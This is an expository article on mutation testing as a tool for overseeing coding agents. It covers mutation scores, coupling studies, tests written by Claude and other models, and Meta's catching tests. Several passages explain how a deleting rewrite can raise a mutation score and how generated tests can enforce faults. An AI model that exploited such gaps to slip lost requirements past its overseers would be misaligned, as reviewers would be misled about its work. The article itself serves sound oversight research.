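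Deleting a statement most directly imitates an agent that rewrites a function and leaves out a guard. `withdraw` has five top-level statements: two guards, the subtraction, the log entry and the return. Deleting each in turn gives five mutants, and T1 to T3 kill three of them. One survivor lacks the guard on non-positive amounts and the other lacks the log entry, so in this small case deletion alone finds both unwritten requirements.

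A test can only kill a mutant that lacks a statement if the test runs that statement in the original program. As *Fault-Based Testing* points out, a suite that kills every deletion mutant must therefore execute every statement. Similarly, a suite must execute every branch to kill all the mutants made by replacing each condition with a constant "true" and a constant "false". Executing every statement doesn't guarantee that a suite kills every deletion mutant, since T1 to T3 execute them all and still miss two deletions.

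Deng, Offutt and Li (2013), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Statement Deletion Mutation Operator*, argue that mutants made only by deleting statements are enough to produce very good tests. According to a later paper's summary of their results, test suites that killed all the deletion mutants scored 92% on average against the mutants from a full set of operators, and deletion produced 81% fewer mutants. The remaining 8% presumably includes changes like M2 and M4, which keep every statement and only move a boundary.

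*Exploring Pseudo-Testedness* (Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn, 2024) looked for statements that tests execute but that can be deleted without making any test fail. It found 722 of them in 27 Java projects. A coarser technique, which deletes the whole body of a method, would have missed 48% of these statements, because tests failed when the entire body was removed.

One of their examples closely resembles T3. A decoder in the Apache Commons library should throw an exception when given invalid input. The test gives it invalid input, catches any exception, and checks inside the catch block that the exception has the right type. If the decoder throws nothing, the catch block never runs and the test passes. Adding a line immediately after the call to fail the test if execution reaches it fixes the problem. Maton and colleagues examined 119 of the removable statements by hand and attributed most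 of them to such gaps in the tests, including missing tests and partial assertions.

Some tools would miss them. The five operators that Offutt and Untch present as sufficient for an analysis that takes less computation do not include deletion, and common Java tools omit it or implement only part of it. Maton and colleagues add that these tools typically do not mutate `throw`, `break` and `continue` statements. Omitting `throw` is serious here because guards in Java use it to reject an input, as guards in Python use `raise`. A team that wants to know whether its guards have tests should check which operators its tool applies before relying on the score.

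### A score for the tests

According to Offutt and Untch, the mutation score measures the quality of the test cases, and "the actual testing of the software is a side effect". The score does not directly measure whether the code is correct. If `withdraw` mistakenly charged a fee of 1 on every withdrawal and T1 mistakenly expected 69, T1 would pass on the original, the tests would still kill M3, M5 and M7, and the raw score would still be 3 out of 8. A correct version of `withdraw` with no tests would score zero.

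Mutation analysis can indirectly expose faults in the original program, because writing a test for a surviving mutant forces somebody to consider what the program should do with a new input. *Fault-Based Testing* contains an accidental example, a program that converts line endings between operating systems. One of the textbook's authors used it regularly and believed it was correct. The initial tests killed one of four mutants, and one of the remaining three was equivalent to the original. A further test, on a file with mixed line endings, should have killed the last two but killed only one. The other survived because the original program failed on that file in the same way as the mutant, which is how the author discovered a fault that the score alone would not have exposed.

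The score of 3 out of 8 also isn't the share of mistakes that the tests would catch. It would be only if mutants occurred in the same proportions as actual faults, which *Fault-Based Testing* calls implausible. Adding ten more mutants as crude as M5 would raise the raw score to 13 out of 18, or 72%, without making the guard or the log any safer. For someone overseeing an agent, the list of surviving mutants is more informative than the percentage because each entry is a specific change that could go unnoticed.

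Even so, people have long wanted to use the mutation score as evidence about code they did not write. DeMillo described a procedure in which a vendor gives a program and its tests to an impartial evaluator. The evaluator reports the score to the customer, who decides whether to accept the software. An objective probability that the program is correct would have been better, but DeMillo thought this infeasible and proposed a level of confidence in the tests instead. A coding agent could take the vendor's role, and the person responsible for the software could take the customer's. However, the procedure depends on mutants that represent the errors the particular vendor is most likely to make.

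### The two hypotheses

Two hypotheses from the early papers connect mutants with faults that no tool has planted. The competent programmer hypothesis is that a programmer who understands the task writes a program that is either correct or "close" to a correct one. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, show what follows from it. Let *f* be the intended behaviour, *P* the program, and Φ the set of all programs close to *P*. Suppose a set of test inputs *D* meets two conditions:

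1. *P*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x* in *D*.
2. For every program *Q* in Φ, either *Q* behaves exactly like *P* on all inputs, or *Q*(*x*) ≠ *P*(*x*) for some *x* in *D*.

The first condition means that *P* passes the tests, and the second that the tests kill every program in Φ that is not equivalent to *P*. By the hypothesis, either *P* is correct or some *Q* in Φ is. If *Q* is correct, then *P* and *Q* both give the right answer on every input in *D*, so the tests do not kill *Q*. By the second condition, *Q* is then equivalent to *P*, so *P* is also correct.

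This conclusion is much stronger than any that a coverage figure supports, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption that a correct program lies in Φ. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) describes the evidence for the hypothesis as inconclusive even for human programmers. Extending it to agents is also doubtful because Budd and colleagues assume a programmer who understands the task well. An agent may write excellent code without that understanding if it has not read the program that prints statements from the log or no longer has the conversation in which a user stated a requirement.

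Even if the hypothesis holds, Φ is usually too large for a tool to generate. The coupling effect is supposed to solve this problem. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) observed in *Hints on Test Data Selection* that tests that uncover simple errors are often also effective against much more complex ones. If so, a tool can generate only a small set of very close programs, such as those with a single change, and rely on the tests that detect them to detect the rest of Φ.

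Budd and colleagues treated this as an open question. They proved that it holds for decision tables, which specify the actions to take for each combination of yes-or-no conditions, but the proof assumes, among other things, that no two rules in a table lead to the same set of actions. Without that assumption, they found two tables with four conditions that agree on eight inputs, which are enough to kill every mutant of the first table, but differ on another input.

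Jia and Harman report that Offutt later stated a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which a test suite that catches every simple fault will also catch a large share of the complex ones. The usual explanation is that a complex change consists of several small ones, and a test that detects one of them will often detect the combination too, unless another change hides its effect. For example, T1 kills a mutant of `withdraw` that adds instead of subtracting and also omits the log entry, because the mutant returns 130.

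In early experiments, tests that killed single-change mutants also killed nearly all mutants that combined several changes. DeMillo reports an experiment on six Cobol programs of 100 to 700 lines, using tests that killed every non-equivalent single-change mutant. Of 300,000 random pairs of changes, only 7 survived without being equivalent to the original program. Pairs selected to be correlated were harder to detect, with 23 such survivors out of 60,000. Jia and Harman describe an experiment by Offutt on three small programs, in which tests developed to kill single-change mutants also killed over 99% of mutants with two or three changes.

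The complex faults in all of these experiments were combinations of mutants, so the experiments do not show that an ordinary programming mistake, let alone an agent's reorganisation of a module, behaves like a few mutants combined. The effect also applies only to suites that kill all the simple mutants, and T1 to T3 do not.

Premise 2 doesn't depend on either hypothesis. M6 survives, so anyone can delete the log entry from `withdraw` without any test failing, whatever mistakes programmers or agents tend to make. A team needs the hypotheses when it has killed all its mutants and wants to infer that its tests would also catch changes the tool never tried.

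## Whether mutants resemble the faults that matter

Premise 3 is that tests good enough to kill mutants will also catch an agent's mistakes. Researchers have examined this premise on human-written code by checking whether a test that reveals a real fault also kills mutants that other tests miss, and whether suites with higher mutation scores detect more real faults. The evidence is stronger for the first relationship than for the second.

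### Mutants and individual faults

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they prepared two versions of the program that differed only by the fix. They also prepared pairs of test suites in which one suite had a single extra test that failed on the faulty version and passed on the fixed one. They then made mutants of the fixed version. If the extra test killed a mutant that the rest of the suite had missed, they counted the fault as coupled to that mutant.

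By this measure, 73% of the faults were coupled to at least one mutant, but often to only a few. The extra test killed 28 additional mutants on average if it ran code that no other test had run. Otherwise it killed only two on average, and 40% of such tests killed none. These few mutants came more often from deleted statements and changed comparisons or logical operators than from other changes. A programmer who inspects only part of a long list of survivors could easily skip the one or two that matter.

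Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, studied whether a mutation tool at Google would have reported a useful mutant while a fault was still in the code. They took 1,502 high-priority bugs in C++, Java, Python and Go, and mutated the lines affected by each fix in both the faulty and the fixed version. A bug counted as coupled if some mutant was possible in both versions, survived the tests that came with the faulty code, and failed the tests that came with the fix. They found that 1,043 bugs, about 70%, were coupled.

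The two definitions give different results for a requirement like the guard in `withdraw`. Suppose a developer forgot the guard on non-positive amounts and added it later, with a test that withdraws −5 and expects an error. In the fixed version, this test kills the mutant that lacks the guard, so Just and colleagues would count the fault as coupled. Under the Google study's definition, it would not be coupled. The faulty version has no guard to delete, and in the fixed version the guard rejects the −5 before any later line runs, so the new test kills no mutant of those lines. The Google figure is therefore more relevant when a requirement is already missing, and the 2014 figure when it is still in the code.

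The 70% is also an estimate of missed opportunities to prevent bugs. To prevent one, a developer would have had to see the mutant and respond with a test that also exposed the bug. Google's tool normally shows at most one mutant per line and seven per file in a change, whereas the researchers generated many more for this analysis. They found that tests usually kill either all the mutants on a line or none of them, so one per line may be enough. They also found that the more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the fewer new mutants survived there, which suggests that developers write tests that do more than kill the mutants they are shown. However, this part of the study was not a randomised experiment.

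Google's tool skips code that developers rarely find worth testing, such as logging statements. This is sensible, but a crude rule of this kind could hide an unwritten requirement. For example, it might also skip `account.log.append(amount)`, even though the customer's monthly statement depends on that line.

*How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* measured coupling on a graded scale that accounts for how many tests fail and why. About 51% of the 144 real faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant, and 9.92% of the 32,002 mutants were strongly coupled to a fault. The share of faults that mutants represent therefore depends on how close the resemblance must be, and most mutants do not closely resemble any of the faults studied.

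### Why the size of a suite distorts the comparison

Just and colleagues also compared mutation scores with fault detection across 35,141 automatically generated test suites. Suites that detected a fault tended to have higher scores. The correlations were usually moderate or strong, and in four of the five programs they were significantly stronger than those for statement coverage. But the researchers did not hold the number of tests constant.

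Test suite size can produce such a correlation on its own. If each of 100 tests kills one mutant that no other test kills, and one of the tests also reveals a real fault, then a random suite of 10 tests has a mutation score of 10% and a 10% chance of revealing the fault. With 50 tests, both figures are 50%. Across suites of different sizes, a higher score therefore goes with better fault detection. Among suites of 50 tests, though, the score is always 50%, whether or not the suite reveals the fault.

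Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, measured how much of the correlation between mutation score and fault detection remains once test suite size is fixed. They used 231 faults in Java programs, from a collection based on the 2014 study, and 68 in C programs. For each fault they drew 10,000 random suites of varying sizes, then 10,000 at each of several fixed sizes. Most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75 when size varied, but fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 when size was fixed.

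High mutation scores still had some value. Papadakis and colleagues compared the 10% of test suites with the highest scores to all suites of the same size. The top suites were significantly more likely to detect the fault for 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults. The average improvement was about 11 percentage points in Java and 46 in C.

These two results are compatible because only a few mutants behave like any given fault. For half of the faults, at least one mutant failed almost the same tests as the fault, with a similarity of 0.9 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. But only about 1% of all mutants had a similarity above 0.5. A mutation score counts all mutants equally, so a suite's score can rise a lot without the suite getting any closer to detecting the fault.

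Holding suite size constant also leaves out one way mutation testing can improve a suite. A team that responds to a surviving mutant usually adds a test, and the larger suite may be better precisely because it is larger. The weak correlations are therefore a poor argument against writing tests for surviving mutants, though they do give good reason not to treat one agent's suite as safer than another's because it scores 80% rather than 70%.

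Coverage has the same problem. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) built 31,000 test suites, 1,000 at each size, by drawing tests at random from those of five large Java programs. Coverage had a moderate to high correlation with effectiveness when they ignored suite size, but typically a low to moderate one when they controlled for it, according to their conclusions as quoted by It Will Never Work in Theory (2021) under the same title. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted effectiveness no better than statement coverage.

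Inozemtseva and Holmes measured a test suite's effectiveness by the number of mutants it killed. They excluded any mutant that survived a program's full test suite, assuming it was equivalent to the original, which removed 35% of the mutants in one program. Their study showed that coverage is an unreliable guide to the mutation score. People often cite it as evidence that coverage fails to predict whether tests find bugs, but it did not test whether either measure is a reliable guide to real faults. The results of Papadakis and colleagues count against relying on the mutation score for that purpose.

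### Claude's tests and human tests

Both sets of coupling results predate the common use of coding agents. Repeating the Google analysis for agents would require faults that agents introduced and tests that reveal them. BOBA-Bench contains both, because its hidden tests fail when an agent breaks earlier work. Until somebody compares these regressions with mutants, the case for premise 3 rests on an analogy with human mistakes. The analogy is weakest when an agent reorganises a whole module.

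*Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* (Leith, 2026) compares human-written tests from the web framework Django and the data library Pandas with tests from Extractor, a reverse-engineering tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote over several weeks. In 78% of the episodes in which Claude wrote or edited Extractor's tests, nobody had directly asked it to.

Leith scored each test separately. One procedure restored the production code to its state before the commit (the recorded change) that introduced the test, then reran the test. A good test should then fail. Another mutated the lines that the commit had changed. A third mutated the code that the test was estimated to run, excluding code that only helps set up the test.

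| Measure | Extractor (Claude) | Django (human) | Pandas (human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that failed after the change was reverted | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| Mutants of the changed lines killed | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Mutants of the code under test killed | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% |

On all three measures, Claude's tests did about as well as the human ones. Leith found broadly similar kill rates for tests that Claude co-wrote in two other projects, 44.8% in Quay and 58.8% in AWX. The result may not extend to other languages or to other companies' models, and it also depends on the model version. AI agents that graded the design of the Quay tests marked 10.3% of those by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models as critically flawed, compared with 3.7% of those by later models.

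The gap between roughly 96% and 50% has more to do with the two kinds of fault than with the quality of the tests. Reverting a commit removes what the test was written to check. If the commit introduced a new function, the test fails because it can no longer call that function. T1 would fail this way if somebody removed all of `withdraw`, but it would still pass if only the log entry were missing. A mutant changes one detail, which a different test may be meant to check. The high revert rates therefore suggest that the tests would detect an agent undoing an entire earlier change, but they are weak evidence that the tests would detect the loss of part of it.

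A kill rate was also a poor guide to whether a particular test was sound. One Extractor test should have checked how a function handled both uppercase and lowercase text, but it checked only uppercase. It killed 57% of its commit's 37 mutants, which looks unremarkable. Of those mutants, 35 affected surrounding code, one changed the uppercase branch, and one changed the lowercase branch. The test killed the uppercase mutant, but the lowercase mutant survived, which revealed a defect in the test that the kill rate didn't show.

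Low kill rates were still useful for deciding which tests to inspect. Leith found a defect in five of the 42 Extractor tests with the lowest kill rates under either form of mutation. A similar check of the 25 tests with the highest rates found none.

### Test suites written from specifications

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers gave coding agents detailed written specifications of 165 command-line applications, without the code, and asked for a complete test suite for each. They graded the suites with an average of 74 mutants per application, each designed to break one requirement in the specification. A test counted only if it passed on the correct program.

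| Model | Mutants killed | Tests that pass on the correct program | Reference tests passed by the model's own implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

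The stronger models understood the specifications well enough to build programs that passed most of the reference tests, but their own test suites missed about half or more of the broken requirements. In one example, the specification required a search command to accept several files, and the mutant ignored the second. Sol's test used only one file, so it passed. In another, the mutant produced a script for the wrong command-line shell. Opus's test requested the right script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned some commands, so the mutant survived.

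The two studies differ most in how they treat missing tests. Leith sampled existing tests and checked whether each one worked, so if Claude never wrote a test for some behaviour of Extractor, that gap could not lower the per-test scores. On TestSuiteBench, every such gap can lower the score, and agents left many. Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contained.

The mutants on TestSuiteBench were also chosen to be harder to kill. Egashira and colleagues preferred mutants that only one reference test detected, and 73% of the final set were of this kind. They discarded any mutant that more than 20% of the unrelated tests could detect. A mutant as crude as M5, which adds every withdrawal to the balance, would probably have been excluded. Leith's mutants came from ordinary mutation operators and were not selected this way.

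The studies also use different standards of comparison. Leith compared Claude with people. Across whole suites, Extractor's tests killed 58.8% of mutants and the human-written tests for a similarly sized part of Django killed 58.3%, so the human suite was also far from complete. TestSuiteBench's reference suites kill every mutant by construction, and an agent that could observe the finished program helped to write them. The benchmark has no human score, so Opus's 55.5% is not evidence that it writes weaker suites than a person would.

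Working conditions might also explain some of the difference. Claude wrote Extractor's tests alongside the code, often straight after fixing a bug, whereas the agents on TestSuiteBench had to derive hundreds of checks from a document. Access to a working program apparently helped little. When Egashira and colleagues gave Sol the finished application as well as the specification, its score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

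For 30 applications with extensive official documentation, Egashira and colleagues gave Sol that documentation in place of their own specification. Its mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. Sol wrote fewer tests, and fewer of them were valid, but the documentation presumably omitted or only vaguely described much of the behaviour that the mutants broke. An agent that writes tests only from a project's documents is likely to leave almost all of the implicit specification untested.

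### Mutants written by language models

The mutants on TestSuiteBench also illustrate an alternative to fixed operators. A conventional tool changes `<=` to `<` regardless of what the comparison is for, whereas a language model can read the surrounding code and propose a mistake, such as handling only the first of several files, that breaks a recognisable requirement.

LLMorpheus, a JavaScript tool that Tip, Bell and Schäfer described in 2024, was an early attempt to generate mutants with a language model. It replaces a fragment of code with a placeholder and asks the model to fill the gap with code likely to introduce a bug. Wang, Chen and colleagues later compared model-made and rule-made mutants using real Java bugs, in *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*. The models' mutants were more varied and behaved more like the real bugs. They were also more likely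 to fail to compile, to duplicate one another or to be equivalent to the original code, so they need more sorting.

Egashira and colleagues found a different weakness when they gave a model a test and asked it for a mutant that the test would kill. Without further instructions, the model sometimes copied values from the test into the fault. One such mutant of a program that manages domain names failed only when the three domains were exactly `site1.test`, `site2.test` and `site3.test`. An ordinary mistake is unlikely to depend on a test's exact values. When the researchers told the model to change the underlying logic, the new mutant kept only the first of three domains, whatever their names.

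Inventing a fault also appears to be easier than writing tests that anticipate it. GPT-5.6 Sol could see the reference tests when it produced the mutants for TestSuiteBench, but its own tests killed little more than a third of them when it had only the specification. A team could therefore have one model propose plausible faults and another write the tests. But mutants derived from a written specification cannot target a requirement that the specification omits. To target the log in `withdraw`, the model would have to work from the code and the program that prints the statements.

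### Losses that ordinary mutants do not represent

Just and colleagues found that stronger or additional operators could have represented 32 of the 95 faults that were not coupled to any mutant, for example by swapping two arguments of the same type. They saw no suitable operator for the other 63, about 17% of all the faults studied. In 37 of these, the developers had chosen the wrong algorithm and had to modify or rewrite it. Petrović and colleagues inspected 50 of their uncoupled bugs and found no obvious operator for 23. They concluded that mutation testing helps to assess whether an algorithm is implemented correctly, but not whether it is the correct algorithm.

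This limitation may matter more for agents, which can replace a whole algorithm in one edit. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) adds that standard operators may overrepresent simple arithmetic and logical bugs and underrepresent the algorithmic and data-structure defects that are common in numerical code.

The clearest gap between mutants and real faults is missing code. Suppose the bank limits withdrawals to 500 a day, but `withdraw` has never enforced this. No line implements the limit, so a mutation tool can't delete or alter one. The tests could kill every mutant of the function, and a customer could still withdraw 5,000 in a day.

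Surplus code causes a related problem. Developers fixed seven of the 63 faults by removing code, such as a special case that should not have been there. The mutants in that study were made from the fixed program, which no longer contained the surplus code. If a tool mutated the faulty program instead, it might delete the special case and produce the correct version. That mutant would survive if no test covered the difference, and a programmer who assumed the original was right might then write a test that protects the fault. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that agents tend to keep old code that developers would remove, so agents could cause this problem fairly often.

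Interactions between distant parts of a program are also hard to represent with mutants. In the charting library JFreeChart, one method read data directly instead of calling a helper method that first checks whether the data exists. Other tests already killed every mutant of the helper, so the test that exposed the fault killed no additional mutants. The same could happen at the bank if a new `transfer` function subtracted money from the balance directly instead of calling `withdraw`. Every guard in `withdraw` could have a good test while `transfer` accepted negative amounts.

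A tool may be able to create a timing or concurrency mutant that no test can detect. Suppose two withdrawals of 80 arrive together for an account holding 100. If both pass the balance check before either subtracts its amount, the balance ends at −60. A lock prevents this by making one withdrawal wait for the other. A tool can delete the lock, but tests that make one withdrawal at a time will still pass. The 73% figure is weak evidence about such faults, because Just and colleagues kept only faults that a test could reproduce and treated tests with varying results as unsuitable.

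Tests can sometimes check a mechanism instead of its effect. Leith describes a Django test for a bug in which the program checked that a file existed and then opened it, so another process could change the file in between. The test checks that the program calls the file-opening function exactly once. Tests normally should not depend on such details, but here the program's safety depends on the mechanism.

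Code can become slower or less secure and still return the same results. An agent might replace a fast lookup with a search through every account, and tests with little data would not reveal the delay. It might also replace a constant-time comparison of secret codes with an ordinary `==`. Both comparisons return the same answer for every pair of codes, but the time `==` takes can help an attacker guess a code piece by piece. A mutant with this change would survive tests that check only the answer, and a reviewer who considered only the answer would classify it as equivalent.

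## Detecting a requirement that the new code has already dropped

Mutation testing can reveal that an agent has deleted a requirement, but only if the team goes back to the code from before the change. If the team mutates only the agent's finished code, the code that implemented the requirement is no longer there to mutate, and the mutation score may even improve.

### A rewrite that doubles the score

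Suppose a user asks an agent to show the available balance in the error message for insufficient funds. The agent rewrites the function like this:

```python
def withdraw(account, amount):
    if amount > account.balance:
        raise ValueError(
            f"insufficient funds: {account.balance} available")
    account.balance -= amount
    return account.balance
```

The message is what the user wanted, but the log entry and the guard against non-positive amounts are gone. All three tests still pass because none checks for either. Line and branch coverage stay at 100%.

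Only four of the eight mutants are possible in this version, because it lacks the guard that M1, M2 and M8 changed and the log entry that M6 deleted. The tests kill M3, M5 and M7 as before, and M4 survives. The raw score therefore rises from 3 of 8 (37.5%) to 3 of 4 (75%). A team that required at least 70% would have rejected the original function and accepted the rewrite. With a tool that only deletes statements, the score would rise from 3 of 5 to 3 of 3.

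The raw mutation score rises whenever an agent deletes code whose mutants all survived. If *K* of *M* mutants were killed and the deleted code accounted for *d* of the survivors, the score goes from *K* / *M* to *K* / (*M* − *d*). Code that an agent can delete without failing a test usually has surviving mutants, so losing unprotected behaviour tends to raise the score. The score can also fall when no behaviour has been lost, for example when an agent adds an untested function and changes nothing else.

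*Latent Mutants* (Sohn, Soremekun and Papadakis, 2025) followed 131,308 mutants through later versions of 13 Java projects. It calls a mutant discarded if developers delete or overwrite the line it changes, and it treats such mutants as no longer useful. That makes sense when a developer deletes a line knowingly, but for someone overseeing an agent, the discarded mutants are the interesting ones, because the lost line may have enforced a requirement. M1, M2, M6 and M8 disappeared from the list of survivors although no test had killed them. Their disappearance is only a warning sign, because they would also disappear if the agent had moved the guard into a helper function and kept its behaviour intact.

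### Mutating the parent version

The parent version is the code as it stood just before the change under review. It still contains the guard and the log entry, so a tool can mutate them. A team could proceed as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, a tool mutates the parent version and lists the survivors. For `withdraw`, these are M1, M2, M4, M6 and M8.
2. Somebody decides which survivors violate a real requirement and writes tests that kill them.
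3. The agent makes its change.
4. The team runs all the tests on the new version and investigates any failure.

For M1, this test could replace T3:

```python
def test_rejects_negative_amount():
    account = Account(balance=100)
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        withdraw(account, -5)
```

The test fails unless the call raises a `ValueError`, so it passes on the parent and fails on both M1 and the agent's version. Adding `assert account.log == [30]` to T1 kills M6 and exposes the missing log entry in the same way.

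The agent's version differs from M1 because it also lacks the log entry and has a new error message. The test still catches it because neither difference affects what happens to a withdrawal of −5. This is a small example of the coupling effect.

The team can also do this after the agent has finished, because version control keeps the parent. Doing it beforehand lets the agent see the failures while it is still working, but waiting lets the team concentrate on the code that changed, which takes much less computing time than mutating the whole code base. *Specification Inference for Evolving Systems* (2023) describes a related technique, commit-aware mutation testing, which considers only mutants whose behaviour the change affects. To find a lost requirement, though, the tool has to mutate the lines in the parent that the agent deleted or rewrote, because the agent's version of those lines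 may have already dropped the requirement.

A team can't count on its ordinary work to produce the missing tests in time. About 11.2% of the mutants that Sohn and colleagues examined survived at first. 3.5% of them died in a later version, after 104 days on average, and an agent could change the same function many times in that period.

The team also has to make this comparison at every change. If the agent drops the guard and nobody notices, the version without it becomes the parent for the next change, and comparing those two versions will not reveal the loss. For a long sequence of requests, like the chains in BOBA-Bench, the team therefore needs to keep its tests from one change to the next or occasionally compare the code with a much older version.

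### Hardening tests and catching tests

The test for M1 protects the parent against future mistakes and exposes a mistake in the agent's version. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) formally defines these two roles. Let *R* be a version of the code and Parent(*R*) the version before it. Passes(*t*, *R*) means that test *t* passes when run on *R*, and Fails(*t*, *R*) means that it fails. Oracle(*t*, *R*) is the result that *t* should give on *R*, either pass or fail. Here the oracle is a judgment about the test's result, whereas Staats and colleagues used the word for the check inside the test.

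A hardening test passes now and could correctly fail on some later version:

Hardening(*t*, *R*) ⇔ Passes(*t*, *R*) ∧ ∃*R*′ [Parent(*R*′) = *R* ∧ Fails(*t*, *R*′) ∧ Oracle(*t*, *R*′) = fail]

A mutant that the test kills can serve as the example of *R*′ if the mutant really is faulty. This definition describes a weak hardening test, because it allows the test to pass on *R* when it should fail. A strong hardening test also satisfies Oracle(*t*, *R*) = pass. In the earlier example where `withdraw` and T1 both include a mistaken fee, T1 is a weak hardening test but not a strong one.

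A catching test fails on the version under review. The catch is weak if the test merely fails, and strong if the failure reveals a real fault:

Weak catch: Fails(*t*, *R*)

Strong catch: Fails(*t*, *R*) ∧ Oracle(*t*, *R*) = fail

To detect a lost requirement, the test must also have passed before the change. A strong catch of a regression therefore satisfies

Passes(*t*, Parent(*R*)) ∧ Fails(*t*, *R*) ∧ Oracle(*t*, *R*) = fail

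A computer can check the first two conditions by running the test twice. The third needs somebody's judgment. The same result, a pass on the parent followed by a failure on the change, can mean four different things, depending on whether each version was correct:

| Parent correct? | New version correct? | Meaning | Possible example in `withdraw` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A regression | The agent dropped the guard by accident |
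| Yes | Yes | An intended change | The bank now wants negative amounts for refunds |
| No | Yes | A repair that the test wrongly blocks | The old guard refused withdrawals of zero, which the bank had always meant to allow |
| No | No | An old fault that has changed form | The log should contain dates. The old version recorded only amounts, and the new one records nothing |

Many automatic test generators don't run their tests on the parent. They work from the current version and keep only tests that pass on it, so those tests can't catch a fault that the current version has just introduced. Harman and colleagues call this the Regression Only Trap. Given the agent's version of `withdraw`, such a tool might generate a test which expects that withdrawing −5 from 100 leaves 105. That test would pass now and fail when somebody restored the guard.

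*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* measured how often this happens. For 145 pull requests (proposed changes to a project), the researchers planted faults in the changed code that the project's own tests missed. A language model then wrote tests for the faulty version and had up to six turns to make each one pass. Depending on the project, 8 to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4 to 4.8% revealed the fault. The model had failed to make these tests pass on the faulty code, and ordinary tools would have discarded them.

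The model had access to the parent version throughout, but this was not enough because the tests had to pass on the new code. Requiring them to pass on the parent instead would help with behaviour that existed before the change, but not with a newly added function, because a test of that function can't run on a version that lacks it.

### Catching tests at Meta

The agent's change can also take the place of a mutant. A tool treats the new version as a possibly faulty copy of the parent and looks for a test that passes on the parent and fails on the new version. Nobody has to predict which line the agent will delete, since the change already exists. The tool can search while the pull request waits for a first human response, which Harman and colleagues say typically takes around eight hours.

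*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on two methods of this kind, which Meta has used since September 2025. Each night, a separate system selects the riskiest of the previous day's changes for testing. In its summary of the project, Meta (2026) says that agents have sped up code changes so much that maintaining conventional test suites is reaching "breaking point". Catching tests need no maintenance because they do not stay in the code base.

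One method, which Becker and colleagues call "dodgy diff" after Meta's term for a proposed change, is based on the assumption that the change is faulty. A language model compares the changed code with its parent and writes tests to tell them apart. For the rewritten `withdraw`, one such test could expect an error for −5. Another could check the exact wording of the old error message, even though the user asked for a new one. Both tests are weak catches, but only the test for −5 is also a strong catch.

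The intent-aware method starts from what the change is for:

1. A language model infers the purpose of the change from the code, its title and its summary.
2. The model lists ways in which an attempt to achieve that purpose could go wrong.
3. For each risk, it creates a mutant of the parent that contains the corresponding mistake.
4. It writes a test that passes on the parent and fails on the mutant.
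5. The system runs these tests on the actual change and keeps those that fail.

When asked to change the error message, the agent might also remove another check in the same function. If it did, a test written to catch a mutant without that check would fail on the agent's version. The agent's actual mistake may not match any mutant exactly, so the method relies on the coupling effect.

Becker and colleagues compared these methods with test generators that were given no information about the change, and with tests that happened to fail on a change and pass on its parent. Altogether they analysed 22,126 tests.

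| Method | Tests generated | Tests that were weak catches | Changes with a weak catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidental catches | 13,001 | 0.2% | – |
| Generator for the parent, no coverage requirement | 4,499 | 2.0% | 3.6% (43 of 1,185) |
| Same generator, tests must add coverage | 1,440 | 0.9% | – |
| ACH, Meta's mutation-guided generator, on the parent | 754 | 0.8% | 1.6% (5 of 322) |
| Change presumed faulty | 1,621 | 2.5% | 4.0% (26 of 654) |
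| Intent-aware | 811 | 6.4% | 7.9% (49 of 617) |

The intent-aware method produced a weak catch for about twice as many changes as the best baseline. Assuming that the change was faulty worked hardly any better than generating ordinary tests for the parent (4.0% against 3.6%). The benefit therefore seems to come more from thinking about what could go wrong with a particular task than from seeing the change.

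The 1.6% for mutation-guided tests comes from a generator that produced only about two tests per change. A team that mutated the parent before the agent started and wrote a test for every important survivor would protect much more behaviour, though this would take more work.

Most weak catches were false alarms. For example, some tests simulated other parts of the system incorrectly or required items to be in an order that did not matter. Becker and colleagues therefore scored the catches with a set of rules and several language models. The models' scores reduced human review by about 70%, and the researchers believe they lost no real faults by discarding the lowest-scoring catches. Some of the rules would suit the rewritten `withdraw` well, because they mark any change in behaviour as suspicious if the purpose of the edit was to reorganise code, remove unused code or only add something new.

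From mid-September to the end of October 2025, the team contacted 41 engineers about catches that looked real. The engineers confirmed eight faults, four of which would have caused serious failures in production. Of the other four, two led to additional defensive code, and the remaining two changes were abandoned. About four in five messages were false alarms, but the engineers needed at most a few minutes to dismiss one.

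They could be that quick because the first message contained no test code. They only had to read a description of the old and new behaviour and say whether the difference was expected. For `withdraw`, the description might be that withdrawing −5 used to raise an error and now returns 105. A bank employee who can't read Python could say whether that change was expected, which makes this form of report useful for oversight.

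The eight faults show that the method can find real problems before they reach users, but nobody counted the faults it missed, so the share it finds is unknown. Meta also selected risky changes in advance, and the results don't separate changes by agents from changes by people.

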